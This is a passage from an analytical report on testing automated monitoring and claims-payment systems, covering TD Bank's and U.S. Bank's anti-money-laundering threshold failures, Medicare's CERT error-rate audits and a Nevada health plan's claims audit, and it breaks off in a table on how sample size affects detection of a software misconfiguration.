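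Even if TD had tested all 40 every year, it would not have examined a single payment of the types it had excluded. A random audit would have reached those payments only if staff had drawn the sample from the bank's ledgers. In a sample of 100 transactions from the ledgers, about 92 would have been ones the software never screened. A sample from the monitoring system's own records would have contained only transactions from the 8% that the software did screen.

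A bank can find such a gap more cheaply by listing every type of transaction it processes and checking that a suitable monitoring scenario covers each one. FinCEN found that TD did not do this for most of the period. The bank's periodic assessments recorded ACH payments as covered, although the software screened only the small international portion. TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that appear only in FinCEN's order.

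But banks do not always close the gaps they find. TD employees proposed a monitoring scenario for domestic ACH payments in 2012, and an executive rejected it. In 2023, the bank compared its old software with a planned replacement. According to one presentation, the new system would screen an estimated $220 billion more in transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Over about six months, executives received at least four presentations on the difference in coverage. According to FinCEN, they neither added temporary controls nor told regulators.

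Faulty data can also prevent the right scenario from checking a payment. In June 2023, 7.31% of TD's outgoing international wires were coded as going to the United States instead of their real destination, so scenarios for high-risk countries could miss them. The bank believed the fault might be ten years old. Rerunning those scenarios with a lower dollar threshold would not have found the wires, because the software would still have treated them as domestic.

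A scenario that a bank has switched off has no threshold to test. In 2011 TD suspended scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. FinCEN found that one of them would have produced more than 150 alerts on a single group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals.

As part of the settlement, FinCEN required TD to engage an independent consultant for a look-back.

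### What supervisors require

New York's Department of Financial Services has one of the more specific rules, Part 504, which requires state-supervised institutions to document their scenarios and thresholds and the assumptions behind them. The rule also requires "ongoing analysis" of all of these, according to Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation Clarifying Transaction Monitoring* (2016). Recor's *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (2021) lists what institutions must test before and after they introduce a monitoring program, including data mapping and transaction coding, the areas where TD Bank went wrong.

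Part 504 does not prescribe how to sample below a threshold or how many cases to review. Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016) says institutions must review their programs at regular intervals that reflect their risks. Each year they must also submit a board resolution or compliance finding on the steps they took to comply, as the *Redline of Proposed vs Final Rule* shows.

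The main federal guidance on this subject was a 2021 joint statement by the US banking agencies on applying the principles of model risk management to systems that detect money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded it on April 17, 2026, in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The same day, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 general guidance on models. Forvis Mazars' *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026) points out that the agencies issued no separate replacement for the money-laundering statement, so the new general guidance now covers those models.

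That guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, advises banks to compare a model's output with real outcomes and to monitor whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. It sets no fixed frequency for these checks and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it.

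Many scenarios may fall outside the guidance, which excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It probably doesn't cover a $10,000 threshold chosen as a round number, but it may cover one that the bank derived statistically. The guidance covers machine-learning models but not generative AI.

Banks still have to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires internal controls and independent testing of their money-laundering programs. Under the 2026 guidance, the agencies can still act when poor management of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. So a bank that stops testing below its thresholds does not breach the guidance, but it may have no defence if its monitoring proves inadequate. Under the procedures in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, published by the US bank supervisors' joint council (FFIEC),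 examiners sample customer accounts and review decisions not to file a SAR. BankersOnline says they also test transactions below the threshold.

Some foreign supervisors set a minimum frequency for reviewing monitoring programs. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells institutions to test thresholds periodically and to aim to review the whole program at least once a year.

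### A year between tests

Banks rarely test more than once a year. Deloitte reports that German banks usually carry out their periodic reviews annually, and the Hong Kong banks that the HKMA examined had review cycles of 12 to 24 months. Luttrell recommends testing every 12 to 18 months.

If a bank tests once a year, a change that happens at a random time continues for six months on average before the next test begins. Completing the test and acting on the results can take much longer. A consultant told TD Bank in 2018 that its scenario testing took twice as long as the industry average. Two years later, the bank's internal auditors found that half of the mandatory scenario reviews had been outstanding for three years.

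In the worked example, the band held about 10 suspicious cases a month. If that number triples just after the annual test, 360 suspicious cases will pass before the next one, 240 more than usual. Suppose the bank instead spreads its 400 reviews over the year, taking about 33 cases from the band each month. Investigators would find an average of one suspicious case a month before the change and three afterwards. If the bank raises an alarm when they find four or more in a month, as in the earlier example of monthly sampling, it would notice the change after about three months on average. About 90 suspicious cases would have passed by then.

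The number of reviews is the same, and the bank can still pool the year's results when setting the threshold. I expect the main obstacle to be organisational, because a bank that treats testing as an annual project has to make it part of investigators' routine work.

Luttrell also advises retesting after a merger, rapid growth, a new product or a shift in the customer base. TD Bank launched Zelle in April 2017 but did not introduce a scenario designed for it until February 2023. A firm rule to retest after every new product could have led the bank to add one years earlier. However, these triggers depend on events the bank knows about, so they can miss a change in launderers' methods.

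### When a model's score replaces the rules

Some banks use machine learning to score payments or customers, and can set their threshold on that score. The band below it might then run from 0.70 to 0.80 instead of from $8,000 to $10,000. Staff still review a sample from the band, but the results have to be interpreted differently.

A model can combine many signs into one score, so a customer who moves $7,000 by each of three routes may score close to the threshold. A below-the-line test can then reach a case that separate rules would leave far below their thresholds. But the cases just below the model's threshold may have little in common. If investigators find 12 suspicious ones, some may involve cash and others foreign wires, and lowering the threshold would also bring in many unrelated cases. The bank may do better to correct how the model scores one type of payment.

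Retraining the model also makes earlier tests obsolete. A customer whose behaviour has not changed may score 0.75 under the old version and 0.60 under the new one. The bank then needs a new band and a new sample, even if it tested the old version recently.

Cases far below the threshold remain a problem, partly because models learn from incomplete data. Deloitte notes that a bank normally knows only about the suspicious transactions it detected itself. A model trained on those may become very good at recognising what the old rules caught but give a low score to a method they never covered. Banks therefore still need to check random samples of low-scoring cases.

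Deloitte proposes a more limited use of machine learning. The bank keeps its fixed rules, and a model learns from investigators' past decisions which alerts to suppress. The model can also use the time they spent on each alert, on the assumption that quick dismissals indicate false alarms. But investigators may also dismiss alerts quickly because they have too many. TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018, and a model trained on decisions made under such pressure could repeat investigators' mistakes. The UAE central bank asks institutions to check that algorithms for reducing false alarms do not suppress activity they should report. To do so, a bank has to sample the suppressed alerts as well as the payments below the threshold.

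A model also cannot score payments it never receives. If TD Bank had replaced its 40 scenarios with a model but kept the same data feeds, domestic ACH payments and most checks would still have gone unscreened.

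## U.S. Bank stopped the test that showed what it was missing

TD Bank tested few of its thresholds, so it learned little about the cases below them. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, tested some of its thresholds for about five years. Investigators found that a large share of the sampled cases were suspicious, and in April 2012 the bank ended the tests instead of lowering the thresholds. The details come mainly from FinCEN's 2018 penalty assessment and from a statement of facts that the Department of Justice published and the bank's parent company accepted as accurate.

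### Alert limits set by staffing

From 2004, U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One part of it, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank added 22 "queries", which were rules like TD Bank's scenarios.

The bank limited how many alerts the software could produce. According to the *Complaint* (2018) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, an account with a high risk score could go without an alert because other accounts had scored even higher. The bank cut the Security Blanket's limit from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six queries that produced the most. For several queries on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report listed more than 57,000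 customers, some perhaps twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

The limits reflected the number of people available. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of query alerts depended increasingly on staffing levels and added, "This is a risk item."

Unlike a fixed threshold, a cap also hides drift. If suspicious transfers double at a bank with a $10,000 threshold, alerts go up. Under a cap of 500, the bank still gets 500 alerts, but an account needs a higher score to be among them. Managers who watch the number of alerts see no change. U.S. Bank could notice such a change only by looking at cases below the line.

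### Half the sampled cases were suspicious

From at least 2007, investigators reviewed a small monthly sample of items that fell less than 10% outside an alert threshold. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 had led to a SAR. The bank's anti-money-laundering (AML) officer gave the rate as 26% in a memo, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.

In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported the past year's results for the four queries he tested. Their average SAR rates ranged from 30% to 80%, and FinCEN puts the overall average at 50%. In the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, prosecutors said the tests regularly produced SAR rates above 25% and as high as 80%.

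If a bank's scores are accurate, the share of suspicious cases falls as the scores fall. The bank should keep reviewing lower-scored cases until finding one more suspicious case costs more than it is worth. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold to $8,000 meant 33 reviews for each additional suspicious case. At U.S. Bank, it would have taken about two, which would cost about $100 at $50 a review.

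The share of suspicious cases is unlikely to drop from 50% just below the line to almost nothing a little further down. Suppose a bank reviews its 500 highest-scoring accounts each month, half of those just below the line are suspicious, and the share halves with every further 500 accounts. The bank would have to review another 2,000 accounts a month before the share fell to about 3%, and it would find roughly 340 more suspicious accounts. The real share may not decline so smoothly, but a rate of 50% at the line means the line is much too high.

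The samples were small but large enough to support that conclusion. Allowing only for sampling error, 17 SARs from 47 items put the true rate between about 23% and 51%, and even 23% would justify a lower threshold. But the tests covered only a narrow band. By 2011 they also covered only four queries, so at least two of the six capped queries went untested.

The rate also seems to have risen, from 36% by late 2009 to an average of 50% in the year to November 2011. The comparison is loose because the two figures may cover different queries, but a fixed cap at a growing bank would produce a rise like this.

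### How the bank ended the tests

On December 1, 2009, the AML officer described the results in a memo to the chief compliance officer. He projected that the bank would file 47% more SARs that year than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, with only 15.6% more staff. He wrote that his staff were already "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to investigate more alerts.

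He asked for a meeting about hiring and got no answer. In April 2010 he sent a similar memo, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

The shortage of investigators blocked other checks too. In July 2010, employees proposed a database that would generate an alert whenever the bank received a subpoena or other legal demand about a customer. They expected 340 alerts a month, which would have given investigators a targeted sample of customers whom the authorities already suspected. The AML officer replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them".

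Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank lacked the investigators to handle more alerts. The bank stopped the tests in about April 2012. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually move above it, and investigators would then review them as usual.

This argument was weak even on its own terms. The employee who devised it admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had in fact moved above the threshold. It also did not account for how long those customers took to cross the threshold, during which they could have laundered money without producing an alert. The Justice Department's statement of facts calls the explanation a pretext. The bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding high SAR rates and it did not have the resources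 to respond.

A stronger argument for limiting alerts is that 30 investigators who receive twice as many alerts and no help may start dismissing suspicious cases in a hurry. The bank would then miss suspicious activity even after its software had flagged it. That risk is a reason to hire investigators before lowering a threshold, or to drop less productive alerts elsewhere, but it does not justify ending the tests. They took very little of the investigators' time and let the bank see how much suspicious activity it was missing because of the staff shortage.

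### What the bank told its regulator

The OCC, which supervised the bank, had repeatedly warned officials not to fit their monitoring to the size of their staff. The employee who wrote the committee's minutes knew the OCC could ask to see them. He left out the real reason for ending the tests, partly to protect himself and his supervisor.

During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents with monthly targets for Security Blanket alerts, the number of query alerts investigated and results from the below-threshold tests. But officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. An examiner who saw a target of 500 alerts might have assumed that the bank had chosen it after assessing the risk.

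When new compliance and AML officers arrived in 2012, the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw AML, told them that the OCC knew about the limits and had at least tacitly approved them. The new AML officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket's cap. In February 2013 the bank replaced the cap with score thresholds set to produce about as many alerts as before. Monthly alerts stayed between 380 and 610.

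Later in 2013, the new officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the alert caps and the risk of missed SARs. The former chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added favourable material. That year the former AML officer told another senior manager that the program was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

The bank also avoided an independent check of SearchSpace, a step the OCC had recommended since 2008. The employee who managed the software wrote the validation himself and had a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that he was not vouching for anything. The employee told him in writing that outside auditors would cost "tens of thousands" and that "you are sufficient" until a regulator insisted.

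In early 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting alerts. The bank gave incomplete answers for several months, until its new AML officer and the OCC both took their concerns to a newly appointed chief risk officer. He had the bank hire outside lawyers to investigate, and it lifted the last caps that year.

### The look-back covered only part of the period

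In its *Consent Order* (2015), the OCC required a look-back and reserved the right to specify what it covered. The bank reanalysed transactions from the six months before it corrected each practice. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN breaks the reports down by cause:

| Reason for the miss | Transactions reviewed from | Late SARs | Value |
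|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate review | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | over $90 million |
| Unmonitored money transfers | January to June 2014 | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | over $380 million |

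FinCEN attributes the 1,528 SARs in the first two rows, on more than $318 million, to alert suppression. The 541 SARs in the second row probably had causes other than the caps, which the bank had removed by then. The Justice Department notes that the bank also expanded what the queries covered.

About one in 11 alerts from the look-back led to a SAR, compared with 50% in the tests. The look-back included other types of failure, but one would also expect a lower rate from cases further below the line.

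The caps had been in place for at least five years. If the caps had made the bank miss as many reportable cases in every half-year as in the periods reviewed, the total would be nearly 10,000. That is a rough guess, because the caps and the bank's business changed over time. The reports were also very late, since even the newest transactions behind the 987 SARs were 16 months old when the OCC ordered the look-back.

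A consultant's work from 2014 supports the test results. The consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the query limits in 2013 and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. That standard is looser than the one for filing a SAR, but the sample shows that the problem continued after the tests stopped. Among 97 accounts below the Security Blanket's limit, 22% had activity with no reasonable explanation.

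The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500. If the lower limit applied for the whole period, the bank would have had to review about 29 extra alerts for each extra SAR. This gives some support to the bank's stated reason for the cut, that queries were more productive. But the bank had also capped the queries that generated the most alerts.

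### Misses that the tests could not find

Under the bank's "90-day rule", a query could not produce an alert on an account that had already produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the account's activity. The rule applied whether or not the first alert had led to a SAR. A review of three queries in 2013 concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2018), the bank admitted to a lower estimate of up to 6,000. Some of these alerts may have concerned customers the bank had already reported.

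To find these cases, staff would have had to list every account that a rule had excluded and sample from that list. Testing just below the line was the wrong way to look for them, because many of the accounts could have been far above it.

From May 2009, the bank also let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, even though it knew that SearchSpace would not monitor these transfers. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Branch employees filled in forms about transfers that looked like money laundering, but the AML department did not investigate the forms until June 2013. The consultant estimated that, as a result, the bank failed to file about 77 SARs between June 2009 and December 2011.

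The software did produce an alert in the case of Scott Tucker, whose illegal lending business brought in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2012, most of which passed through U.S. Bank. In April 2011, cash withdrawals from his brother's account triggered an alert. An analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee hesitated to contact such a valuable customer. With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a SAR. The bank did not report Tucker until November 2013, after prosecutors had sent a subpoena. A sample of unflagged cases would not have included this one, because the mistake came after the alert.

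### What it cost to know, and not to know

The penalties came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), a law firm's summary. Prosecutors filed two felony charges against U.S. Bancorp and agreed to defer them for two years. The agreement carried a $528 million penalty, including $75 million payable to the OCC. FinCEN's penalty was $185 million, but the bank had to pay only $70 million on top of the other settlements. The Federal Reserve (2018) added $15 million and ordered U.S. Bancorp to adopt procedures for answering examiners fully.

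U.S. Bank also spent more than $200 million improving its program after 2015. By 2018 it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, up from about 30.

While the caps lasted, however, the department had an incentive not to test. Every bad result meant more reports to file and more investigators to hire, while a good result would have saved the department nothing. Missed reports mainly harmed law enforcement and the victims of crime.

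The results could also serve as evidence against the bank. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argued that the violations were wilful partly because officials knew from the tests that they were missing suspicious activity. Avoiding tests so as not to create such evidence may not protect a bank, because FinCEN can establish wilfulness in a civil case by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness, and it had already told banks that it considered caps based on staffing reckless. TD Bank had few test results and still pleaded guilty.

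The settlement with U.S. Bank still allowed action against individuals. In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his tenure. In *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020), Paul, Weiss describes this as the first time FinCEN had penalised a bank compliance officer for such failures. ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, reported that some people thought the fine could be illegal, because technically only AML officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a program. Under that view, the executives between them would not be accountable, even though they may decide whether an AML officer's request for staff reaches the board.

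### Who should run the test and see the results

At U.S. Bank, one employee managed the monitoring software, ran the below-threshold tests, wrote the minutes of the committee that discussed them and prepared the software's validation. He reported the results to the AML officer, who passed them to the chief compliance officer, and all three had some reason to prefer fewer alerts.

The OCC's 2015 order addressed part of this problem. It required statistically valid methods for checking thresholds. Internal auditors had to report every deficiency and its correction deadline to the board's audit committee and to a compliance committee made up mostly of directors who did not work for the bank. Both committees were to receive monthly updates on the corrections. For two years, the bank had to meet with FinCEN annually to justify its staffing and describe any independent testing.

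The order did not specify who should run the below-threshold tests. Investigators have to review the cases, because few others can recognise suspicious activity. But internal auditors could draw the sample and report the SAR rate directly to the board's committee, and only that committee should be able to end the tests. The bank could also decide in advance what rate would oblige it to lower a threshold, before anyone knows how many new investigators that would require.

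The test results needed to reach somebody who could approve more investigators and would have to explain a refusal. The people at the bank who were closest to the tests already wanted lower thresholds. Sending the results to an outsider is not enough by itself, since the OCC had some of them by 2010 and the bank kept the caps until 2014.

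## Health insurance claims paid without a human reading them

A health insurer loses money when its software pays a claim it should have stopped, so it has a stronger reason to look for misses than U.S. Bank, which lost no money of its own on the suspicious payments it missed. But the company that runs the software often pays claims with someone else's money. Medicare, the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, hires private contractors to process claims, and many employers do the same for their staff. Most audits in this field therefore check a contractor's work on behalf of whoever funds the claims.

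### How software decides a claim

A claim is a set of codes for the patient, the provider, the diagnosis and each service, and it normally arrives without medical records. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the process in *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026). The report covers traditional Medicare, which pays providers for each service.

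The software first checks that the patient and provider are enrolled and that the claim is complete. It then compares the claim with earlier ones and rejects exact duplicates. If two claims are merely similar, the software applies further rules or a member of staff decides whether one is a duplicate, since a surgeon may have performed the same operation on both knees.

For doctors' services, outpatient care and equipment, the software next applies more than 4.5 million coding edits. These are rules about which services providers may not bill together and how many units of a service are plausible. One edit stops a charge for a heart-rhythm strip on top of a full electrocardiogram, because the strip is part of the full test. Another stops a claim for trimming 13 toenails. If Medicare has a written coverage policy for the service, the software can also check whether the diagnosis meets it. Finally,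 it looks up the price, subtracts the patient's share and pays the rest.

By law, contractors must pay a claim with no apparent problems within 30 days or owe interest. In fiscal year 2023, they processed more than 1.1 billion claims and paid about $431.5 billion, or roughly $390 per claim.

Published figures on how many claims software decides alone are old. In 1993 federal auditors reported that computers resolved 90% of Medicare claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Raises Concerns Over Handling of Medicare Claims*. People reviewed the other 10%, and nine times out of ten the reviewer had no medical background. A narrower count for 2012 covers reviews in which Medicare's contractors might ask a provider for records. They carried out about 1.4 million, or about one for every 700 claims. AAPC, an association of medical coders, takes the 1.4 million figure from the Government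 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Software can check whether a claim follows the rules, but not whether the patient needed or received the service. It can approve a claim for trimming ten toenails even if nobody trimmed any.

### Medicare's yearly random audit

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, audits a random sample of claims every year through its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) program. CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes the steps.

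CMS samples about 37,500 of the claims submitted in a year, drawing separately from hospital inpatient stays, other institutional care, doctors' and similar services, and medical equipment. The sample includes both paid and denied claims, some handled by staff and others auto-adjudicated, meaning software alone decided them.

Reviewers then ask the provider for the patient's records and may also ask the doctor who ordered the service. If nothing arrives within 75 days (60 days starting with the 2026 report), they count the claim as an error, though they still review late records that arrive before the reporting deadline. Nurses, doctors and certified coders compare the records with the claim and decide whether the contractor paid or denied it correctly.

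An error can affect all or part of a payment. In one of CMS's examples, a laboratory billed for a blood count and sent the results, but there was no sign that a doctor had ordered the test. In another, a provider billed for an office visit at one level, but the records supported only the level below, so part of the payment was still proper.

CMS weights the results to project them onto all claims submitted in the period. It also reports each error to the contractor, which recovers overpayments and pays back underpayments. Providers can appeal, and the published rate reflects the final decisions. CMS also adjusts for hospitals, because some services in a wrongly billed inpatient stay would have been payable as outpatient care. It estimates that payable amount by repricing a random subsample of inpatient claims.

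Improper payments made up 6.55% of Medicare fee-for-service payments in 2025, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66% a year earlier, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026). The rate rose to 7.32% in 2026, or $33.96 billion, as Hospice News reported in *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). Rates vary widely by type of claim: in 2025 they were 24.12% for medical equipment and 3.15% for hospital inpatient stays, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. The hospital errors still cost about twice as much ($4.61 billion compared with $2.27 billion).

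These rates cover all claims, so the rate for auto-adjudicated claims alone could differ somewhat. Suppose software still decides 90% of payments by value. With an overall rate of 6.55%, the rate for the payments software decides would be 7.3% if staff made no errors on the remaining 10%, and 5.1% if a fifth of what staff approved was improper.

At an improper payment rate of 6.55%, an average claim of $390 contains about $26 of improper payment. Obtaining the records and having a nurse read them would probably cost more than that, so reviewing every claim this way would lose money.

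### A smaller sample and a late result

The federal government first measured Medicare's error rate in 1996. Until 2002 it used samples of about 6,000 claims, which CMS says were too small to give separate rates for each contractor or type of service. CMS later reviewed 50,000 claims a year, then permanently cut the number to 37,500 starting with the 2025 reporting year, according to The O&P EDGE, a trade publication for makers of artificial limbs and braces. If the design is otherwise unchanged, the cut increases the sampling error by about 15% (√(50,000/37,500) ≈ 1.15).

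This makes little difference to the national rate. If all claims were worth the same and CMS drew them by simple random sampling, the 95% margin around 6.55% would grow from ±0.22 to ±0.25 percentage points. The real margin is wider because a few expensive claims can change the estimate substantially. CMS's standard allows a margin of up to ±3 points. The 0.77-point rise in 2026 would clearly be real if the margin were ±0.25, but it could easily be due to chance if the margin were near ±3.

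The cut reduces precision more for the rates of individual services. If the sample for a service falls from 100 claims to 75, the margin around a 10% error rate grows from about ±6 to ±7 points, even in the simple case.

CERT can track large changes from year to year. The error rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 17.2% to 11.8% between the 2024 and 2025 reports, according to *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025*, by the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL. But the results arrive late. The 2026 rate, published in November 2026, covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025, which were by then 16 to 28 months old. Contractors learn of individual errors earlier, but a few scattered errors are weak evidence that software has started to fail.

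### Why the error rate is not a fraud rate

Most errors that CERT finds are cases of insufficient documentation, according to MedPAC. Many of those payments were probably for real and necessary care. In CMS's example, the laboratory evidently ran the blood test.

A false claim can pass the audit if the records look right. Reviewers rely largely on what the provider sends them, and a clinic that bills for visits that never took place can also make up notes for them. The steps CMS describes do not include asking the patient.

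Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor who has written on health care fraud since the 1990s, argues that audits based on reviewing records can catch honest providers' mistakes but can miss fraud. People who set out to steal learn which claims the software pays, and they can supply paperwork to match. To measure fraud, auditors would have to confirm independently that the service took place, for example by contacting patients.

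CMS describes the CERT result as the share of payments that did not meet Medicare's requirements, and warns readers not to treat it as a "fraud rate". This warning addresses the criticism that the figure is misleading, but the audit still doesn't estimate how much Medicare pays for services that nobody provided.

CMS's main process for ranking weaknesses in Medicare does not fill the gap either. GAO found in November 2026 that the process scores the likelihood of improper payments, not of fraud, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026). When GAO asked for Medicare's fraud risk profile, officials did not recognise the term. The health department accepted three of GAO's four recommendations but rejected the one to add comprehensive fraud assessments to the process.

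Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, can have a low error rate in a state where fraud is suspected. Federal rules require a similar audit of each state every three years. Oklahoma's latest rate was 0.15%, compared with a national average of 6.12%, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026). Auditors had reviewed 288 claims and 125 eligibility decisions and found one claim in error. Meanwhile, Oklahoma's attorney general was investigating how the state's Medicaid agency had handled an alleged fraud in which an international crime ring was believed to have enrolled thousands of people.

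The alleged fraud may have taken place after the period the auditors reviewed, but they could easily have missed it anyway. If one enrolment in 200 were fraudulent, more than half of random samples of 125 would contain no fraud. Even when a sample did include a fraudulent enrolment, a reviewer might not recognise a well-documented false identity.

A false claim that Medicare accepts can also cost other insurers money, because many patients have a second policy that covers their share of the bill. GAO describes a urinary catheter scheme in which some of these insurers paid their part of potentially fraudulent claims. CMS had not shared what it knew about such claims. Representatives of private insurers estimated that their plans may have paid tens of millions of dollars.

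In 2026 CMS held back $243.8 million of Minnesota's Medicaid funding for one quarter because spending on certain services and providers looked suspicious. It then reviewed 330 of the claims and found that 78 (24%) did not meet its requirements, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota*. From that sample CMS projected a loss of $112.8 million for the state. The errors were in documentation, so the sample supports a demand for repayment but does not show how many of the services were fake.

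### Checking the company that processes the claims

TRICARE, the health program for US military personnel and their families, uses audits to enforce its contracts with its contractors. Under the Military Health System's *Quarterly and Annual Claims Payment and Data Accuracy Reviews* (2021), the government draws a random sample of claims, stratified by the amount paid, and sends the contractor the list. The contractor has 45 days to send the files to an outside review company. The contractor can contest an error within 30 days, normally once per claim, and the government's decision is final.

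This avoids the problem at U.S. Bank, where one employee ran both the software and the tests. The TRICARE contractor can't choose which claims the reviewers see. It also can't improve its score by correcting a claim after the government draws the sample, because reviewers consider only what the contractor had done by then.

The reviewers look for errors such as a wrong price, a missing authorisation, a duplicate payment or a miscalculated patient share. They see medical records only if the contract requires them. Without records, they can find faults in the contractor's software and staff work, but they are even less likely than CERT reviewers to detect a service that the patient did not need or receive. Stratifying by amount lets the government concentrate on expensive claims, where errors cost most. Errors on small claims could then escape notice, and the manual provides for a separate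 annual study of low-value claims under some contracts.

Australia checks claims on its own Medicare program much faster, but the claims listed for checking don't include those that software decides alone. Under Services Australia's *Patient Claims quality checking processing*, staff check a random selection of the previous day's work, covering claims that staff processed manually and online claims in which an officer intervened. The checkers send their findings to the officer responsible, usually the same day, which is a good way to correct a clerk's mistake before it becomes a habit.

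### Nevada's two audits of the same claims

Nevada's health plan for public employees pays an administrator, HealthSCOPE Benefits, to process its claims. An outside auditor, Claim Technologies Incorporated, reviewed a stratified random sample of 200 medical and dental claims from July to September 2021 and ran its own software over every line of all 211,811 claims from that period. Its *Comprehensive Claim Administration Audit* (2022) reports both sets of results.

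| Check | Claims covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 2 claims underpaid, by $177.81 in total |
| Scan for duplicate payments | All | 304 lines, $38,669 |
| Scan for overbilled spinal treatment | All | 1,215 lines, $42,848 |
| Scan for excluded dental services | All | 764 lines, $204,920 |

HealthSCOPE had paid 99% of the claims in the random sample correctly, above the 98% that its contract guaranteed. Its accuracy weighted by value was 99.29%, just above the guaranteed 99%. Because it met both guarantees, it owed no penalty. But two errors in 200 claims leave a lot of uncertainty. If this had been a simple random sample, the true share of correct payments could have been anywhere from 96.4% to 99.9%, so HealthSCOPE could have passed while falling short of the 98% guarantee.

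The amounts from the scan are potential errors. The auditor picked 50 of the most promising cases and asked HealthSCOPE to explain each one. HealthSCOPE agreed that it had paid six duplicates, worth $3,368.90 in total, all on claims that a person had processed. The auditor warned against extrapolating from these results because the sample was targeted.

HealthSCOPE disputed the spinal cases, replying that it had paid according to the plan's benefits. The provider had billed for treating five or more regions of the spine when the diagnosis supported only two. Software alone had paid one of the two claims tested. The auditor also found nine payments for dental services that it considered excluded, but it put much of the blame on the plan document, which was vague about those services or didn't mention them.

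The auditor also applied Medicare's coding edits to the same claims. About 1,200 lines, with about $509,000 in allowed charges, failed, though some lines may have been counted twice. Nevada's plan did not have to follow Medicare's edits, so these were possible savings rather than mistakes by HealthSCOPE.

The two methods mostly found different errors. Both incorrect payments in the random sample were too low, while the duplicates, spinal treatment and dental services were possible overpayments. The sample was too small to find the duplicates reliably. Even if each of the 304 duplicate lines belonged to a different claim, a simple random sample of 200 claims would have had only a 25% chance of including at least one. For the spinal lines, the chance would have been between 35% and 68%, depending on how many claims contained them. To count a spinal line as an error, a reviewer would also have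 had to reject HealthSCOPE's reading of the plan.

### One wrong setting, thousands of claims

Both underpayments in Nevada's random sample came from the software. It charged one patient $14.01 for a laboratory test that should have been free, and it applied $163.80 in cost sharing to an office visit for Covid testing that should have had none. A wrong software setting will repeat the same error on every similar claim until someone corrects it, whereas a clerk who miscalculates a patient's share usually gets only one claim wrong.

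Suppose an administrator processes 210,000 claims a quarter, about as many as HealthSCOPE. On the first day of a quarter, somebody sets the software to charge patients $15 for a test that should be free. If the test appears on one claim in 200, the software will overcharge 1,050 patients by the end of the quarter. A random audit of 200 claims has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The table shows how that chance depends on how common the test is, assuming that reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it.

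| Claims affected | Wrong claims per quarter | Chance that a quarterly sample includes one | Average wait | Wrong claims by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10,500 | over 99.9% | 1 quarter | 10,500 |
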